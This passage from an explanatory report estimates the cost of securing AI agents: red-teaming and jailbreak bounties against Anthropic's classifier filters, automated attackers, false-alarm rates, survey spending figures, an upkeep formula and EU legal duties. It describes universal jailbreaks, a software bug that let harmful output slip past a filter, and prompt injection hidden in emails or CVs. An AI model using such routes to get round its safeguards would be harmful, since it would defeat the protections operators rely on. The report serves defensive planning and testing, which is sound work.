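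The saving is better established than the gain in robustness. Testers found one serious weakness in the final version in about 198,000 attempts. At the old version's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but still one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the prizes and four of the eight test questions in the meantime.

The computing figures don't include the work that went into reducing the filter's cost. The paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and an operator with a small team could not repeat their work. Some of the saving took less effort. Newer models and a more efficient setup cut the larger filter's computing cost to a third, before counting any saving from the smaller one.

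### Searching for new attacks

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, which is about a working year for one person. Anthropic paid them for results, with a top prize of $35,000, but at $100 an hour their time would have cost about $174,000. The top prize in the first version's programme was $15,000. Anthropic invited 405 people to that programme, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

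Public competitions look much cheaper. Prize money came to about $4.60 per successful attack in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, and about $2.80 in the larger Agent Red Teaming challenge. These averages include many near-identical attacks and many attacks on weak models, and they exclude the cost of the staff who wrote the scenarios and the computing that ran the agents. A developer whose model already resists nearly all attacks would have to pay far more for each new weakness.

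Automated attackers replace some of this labour with computing. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production GPT-5 models. If OpenAI trained a similar attacker for every new model, it would about double the computing it uses for reinforcement learning. OpenAI saved some work by turning existing training tasks into attack scenarios.

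Cunningham and colleagues conclude that people still have to attack the system periodically, because developers who rely on automated tests may defend only against those tests. Expert testers outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most questions in a field) for the third version in the table, although they needed a lot of effort and their own automated tools.

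Testers also have to attack the whole product. In the first programme, one report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. The filter had detected the harmful answer, but a bug in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through before stopping it.

### False alarms and faulty repairs

A filter also makes a model less useful when it blocks an honest request. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues found that the first version of their filter raised the share of requests the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was not statistically significant.

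Anthropic later reported an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, because Cunningham and colleagues measured their own copy of the older design. The third version refused fewer requests than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues count every refused request, so their 0.05% may include some real attacks.

The same false-alarm rate can disrupt an agent more than a chatbot, because an agent makes many calls in one task. If a filter checks 40 calls and wrongly blocks each with a probability of 0.05%, independently of the others, it would interrupt about 2% of tasks. At 0.38%, it would interrupt about 14%. At 6.9%, the false-alarm rate of the small filter in *BrowseSafe++*, it would interrupt about 94% of tasks with 40 page visits.

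Repairs can cause larger disruptions. On November 17, 2026, a system that US National Security Agency employees use to share classified information went down, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to the patching of vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Several other people gave the same explanation in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Three days later the network appeared to be working again, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*.

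Other organisations had outages in the same month. In *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, Starks (2026) reports that federal officials and lawmakers thought a rush to patch AI-discovered flaws was probably a cause. The NSA's repair was to ordinary software, not an AI agent, but an agent's operator faces the same choice. Testing a patch for a week leaves the agent exposed for another week, and installing it at once may stop the agent from doing its job.

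### What companies say they spend

Surveys give a rough idea of how much companies spend on securing agents, though most come from firms that sell security products or advice. The security vendor Arkose Labs commissioned a survey of 300 leaders at large organisations in February 2026. On average, the organisations put about 6% of their security budgets towards AI-agent risk, and 10% of them did not track this spending separately.

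US enterprises spend an average of $2.48 million a year on cybersecurity, according to Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), so a 6% share for AI agents would be about $150,000. They spend twice as much, about $300,000, on penetration testing (attempts by people or software to break into the company's systems), which Pentera sells.

Security budgets vary so much that the average may describe few companies. Jones (2026) reports in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* that a survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search found budgets ranging from about $1 million at companies with revenue up to $100 million to more than $30 million at the largest companies. Six percent of those budgets would be about $60,000 and more than $1.8 million.

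Even these sums overstate what companies spend on upkeep. Arkose Labs asked about the risk from AI agents in general, including other people's agents that attack the company, and the money may cover new purchases as well as recurring work. About 45% of respondents said the security team handled the risk day to day, and about 35% said several teams shared it. When teams share the work, some of the hours will appear in other budgets or in none.

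Ratios of this kind can mislead in other ways. RH-ISAC, the retail and hospitality industry's security group, surveyed 201 heads of security for its *CISO Benchmark 2026*. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that IT spending averaged 3.9% of revenue and security spending 0.75%. Those figures would make security 19% of IT spending, but the reported share is 5.8%. Averages taken over companies of very different sizes don't have to agree, but the gap is a reason to be careful about applying any one of them to a particular company.

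Forecasts disagree about whether funding will become easier to find. Security spending rose 12% in 2025 according to the consultancy BCG, but only 5% in the IANS survey. McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* projects growth of about 2.5% a year over the next three years, while the share for technology that manages AI agents more than triples to 15%. If both projections are right, most of the money for securing agents will have to come from other parts of the security budget.

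Surveys of incidents are no more precise. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, published two within a week. The first, which the agent-security vendor Zenity paid for, found that 47% of respondents had had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year (Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026)). The second, for the vendor Token Security, put the figure at 65%, and 35% reported financial losses (Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026)). Predicting the number of incidents from these figures would lead to quite different budgets, and neither measures how many incidents each company had.

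Maintenance figures for ordinary software can't be applied directly to the cost of securing AI agents. In the late 1970s, Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins surveyed business programmers and found that about half of their time went on maintenance. Most of that maintenance was improvements that users had asked for, and less than a fifth was fixing errors. Applying "half" to an AI agent would therefore mix new features with security work. The software of the time also didn't face attackers who changed their attacks every week.

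### A formula for yearly upkeep

An operator can do better by estimating each cost separately:

yearly upkeep = M + (K × R) + (I × D) + (C × F)

M is the fixed cost of monitoring. K is the number of changes to tools, models and rules in a year, and R is the cost of retesting after each change. I is the number of incidents, and D is the cost of each. C is the number of calls the agent makes, and F is the filter's cost per call.

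The table applies this to a small agent and a large one. The inputs are illustrative, and staff time costs $100 an hour.

| Input | Small agent | Large agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 5 | 40 |
| Users | 50 | 5,000 |
| Monitoring hours a year | 200 | 200 |
| Changes a year | 30 | 170 |
| Retest hours per change | 2 | 9 |
| Incidents a year | 1 | 4 |
| Cost per incident | $5,000 | $17,000 |
| Calls a year | 250,000 | 25,000,000 |
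| Filter cost per call | $0.0011 | $0.0011 |

In this estimate, each tool changes four times a year, and the model and the general rules together change ten times. Four is plausible because PromptArmor saw 37% of connectors change within six weeks, which would imply at least three changes per connector each year. A retest covers every tool the agent has, because a changed tool can open a new attack path through any of the others. It takes one hour plus 12 minutes per tool.

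A survey of 600 heads of security by the vendor Trellix gives a starting point for estimating the cost of an incident. Detection and response took 15 hours on average, according to *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026). If three people work for all of that time at $100 an hour, they cost $4,500. The example adds $500 for each affected user, with each incident affecting one user of the small agent or 25 users of the large one.

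The filter's cost has two parts, computing and false alarms. If a model call costs one cent and the filter adds 1%, the computing costs $0.0001 per call. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.5 calls in a thousand and each mistake wastes $2 of someone's time, false alarms cost $0.001 per call, ten times as much.

The next table also includes two agents in between, which separate the effect of tools from the effect of users.

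| Yearly cost | 5 tools, 50 users | 40 tools, 50 users | 5 tools, 5,000 users | 40 tools, 5,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Retesting | $6,000 | $153,000 | $6,000 | $153,000 |
| Incidents | $5,000 | $5,000 | $68,000 | $68,000 |
| Filter | $275 | $275 | $27,500 | $27,500 |
| Total | $31,275 | $178,275 | $121,500 | $268,500 |

With eight times as many tools, retesting costs more than 25 times as much, because there are more changes and each takes longer to test. The filter's cost is proportional to the number of users. Incidents also increase with users in this calculation, but in reality their number and cost would depend on the tools too.

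Upkeep per user falls from $626 for the small agent to $54 for the large one. A company with 50 users and 40 tools would pay almost $3,600 per user, so it would have a strong reason to remove tools that few people need. Total upkeep for the large agent is also more than four times $60,000, which is 6% of a $1 million security budget.

The retesting estimate depends on how the agent works. If permission rules and isolation let the operator test each changed tool in two hours, regardless of how many other tools the agent had, retesting the large agent would cost $34,000 instead of $153,000. The operator would have to weigh this saving against the tasks the restricted agent could no longer do, which the formula leaves out.

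The choice of filter can matter even more. The large agent's filter would cost about $249,000 a year at the first Constitutional Classifiers' rates for computing and refusals. It would cost nearly $3.5 million a year at the *BrowseSafe++* filter's false-alarm rate, almost all of it in users' wasted time. The operator would probably switch that filter off or use it only before the riskiest actions.

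R should include the cost of faulty repairs. If one change in a hundred causes an outage that costs $20,000, outages add an average of $200 to the cost of each change, or $34,000 a year for the large agent.

The terms also affect one another. An operator who halves retesting will save money at first but may have more incidents later. Incidents can also rise when attackers get a better model, even if the operator changes nothing. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two plans, such as adding ten tools or adding none, than for predicting a bill to the nearest thousand dollars.

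### What operators could record

Most companies lack the records to fill in such a formula. Only 23% of the security leaders in BCG's survey monitor or log their agents, and fewer than 20% have a way to detect prompt injections. BCG ran the survey in March 2026 with GLG, a firm that connects clients with experts, and received 302 responses. Four measures would supply much of the missing data.

The first is the time to repair. An operator should measure it from when someone reports a weakness until every user has the repair, which may be well after engineers finish writing it. The operator has to record the hours of work separately, because the formula uses both.

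Another useful measure is how long each repair lasts before an attacker or a tester gets past it. Suppose an operator has made ten repairs and watched each for at least 90 days. Four failed, after 20, 35, 60 and 90 days, and the other six still hold. It is better to report that 60% were still holding after 90 days than to give the failures' average of 51 days, which understates how long repairs last because it leaves out the six that still work.

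This measure also needs a record of the effort spent attacking each repair, because a repair that nobody attacks will never fail. Cunningham and colleagues report both the number of attempts and the hours spent. The one serious weakness in their final version took 30 hours to find. An operator could give a tester ten hours with each repair every quarter, then compare the share that survive from quarter to quarter.

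Recording how many hours of retesting each new tool requires would show whether the agent is becoming harder to maintain. If the sixth tool took two hours and the fortieth took nine, the operator is spending the extra time on combinations of tools. If both took two hours, either the design keeps the tools separate or the tests miss the combinations. Testing attacks that use two tools together would help the operator tell which.

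To count false alarms per thousand calls, someone has to check what the filter blocked, for example by reviewing a random sample of 200 blocked calls each month. The operator can also run a new filter on real traffic before letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month. They also need to know how many test attacks the filter catches, because a filter that never blocks anything has a false-alarm rate of zero.

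### The legal minimum

European Union law sets a minimum for some of this work. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies sell or otherwise supply commercially. It would normally apply to a browser extension or a downloadable agent, but it mostly excludes services that run entirely on the provider's servers.

Makers of these products must deal with vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. During this time they have to test the product regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay, generally with free security updates. Each update must then remain available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later.

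The main duties start on December 11, 2027, but makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since September 11, 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of it, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

These rules suit ordinary flaws, such as a missing check on who sent a message, better than they suit prompt injection. A maker can add the missing check and show that it has done so. Retraining a model that obeys some planted emails lowers the attack's success rate but never brings it to zero for every wording, so it is less clear what would count as a fix.

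The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring lasting robustness, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which usually excludes an agent that only sorts someone's email. Providers must design high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also protect these systems against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how they behave, and monitor the systems after sale. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its provider would have to consider that a CV might contain hidden instructions.

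Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026, for uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2027, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. The amended text gives the dates that now bind providers.

A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements generally also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, though not its requirements for accuracy and robustness. Neither law sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of retests, so providers have to decide how much testing is enough and be ready to justify their choice to a regulator.
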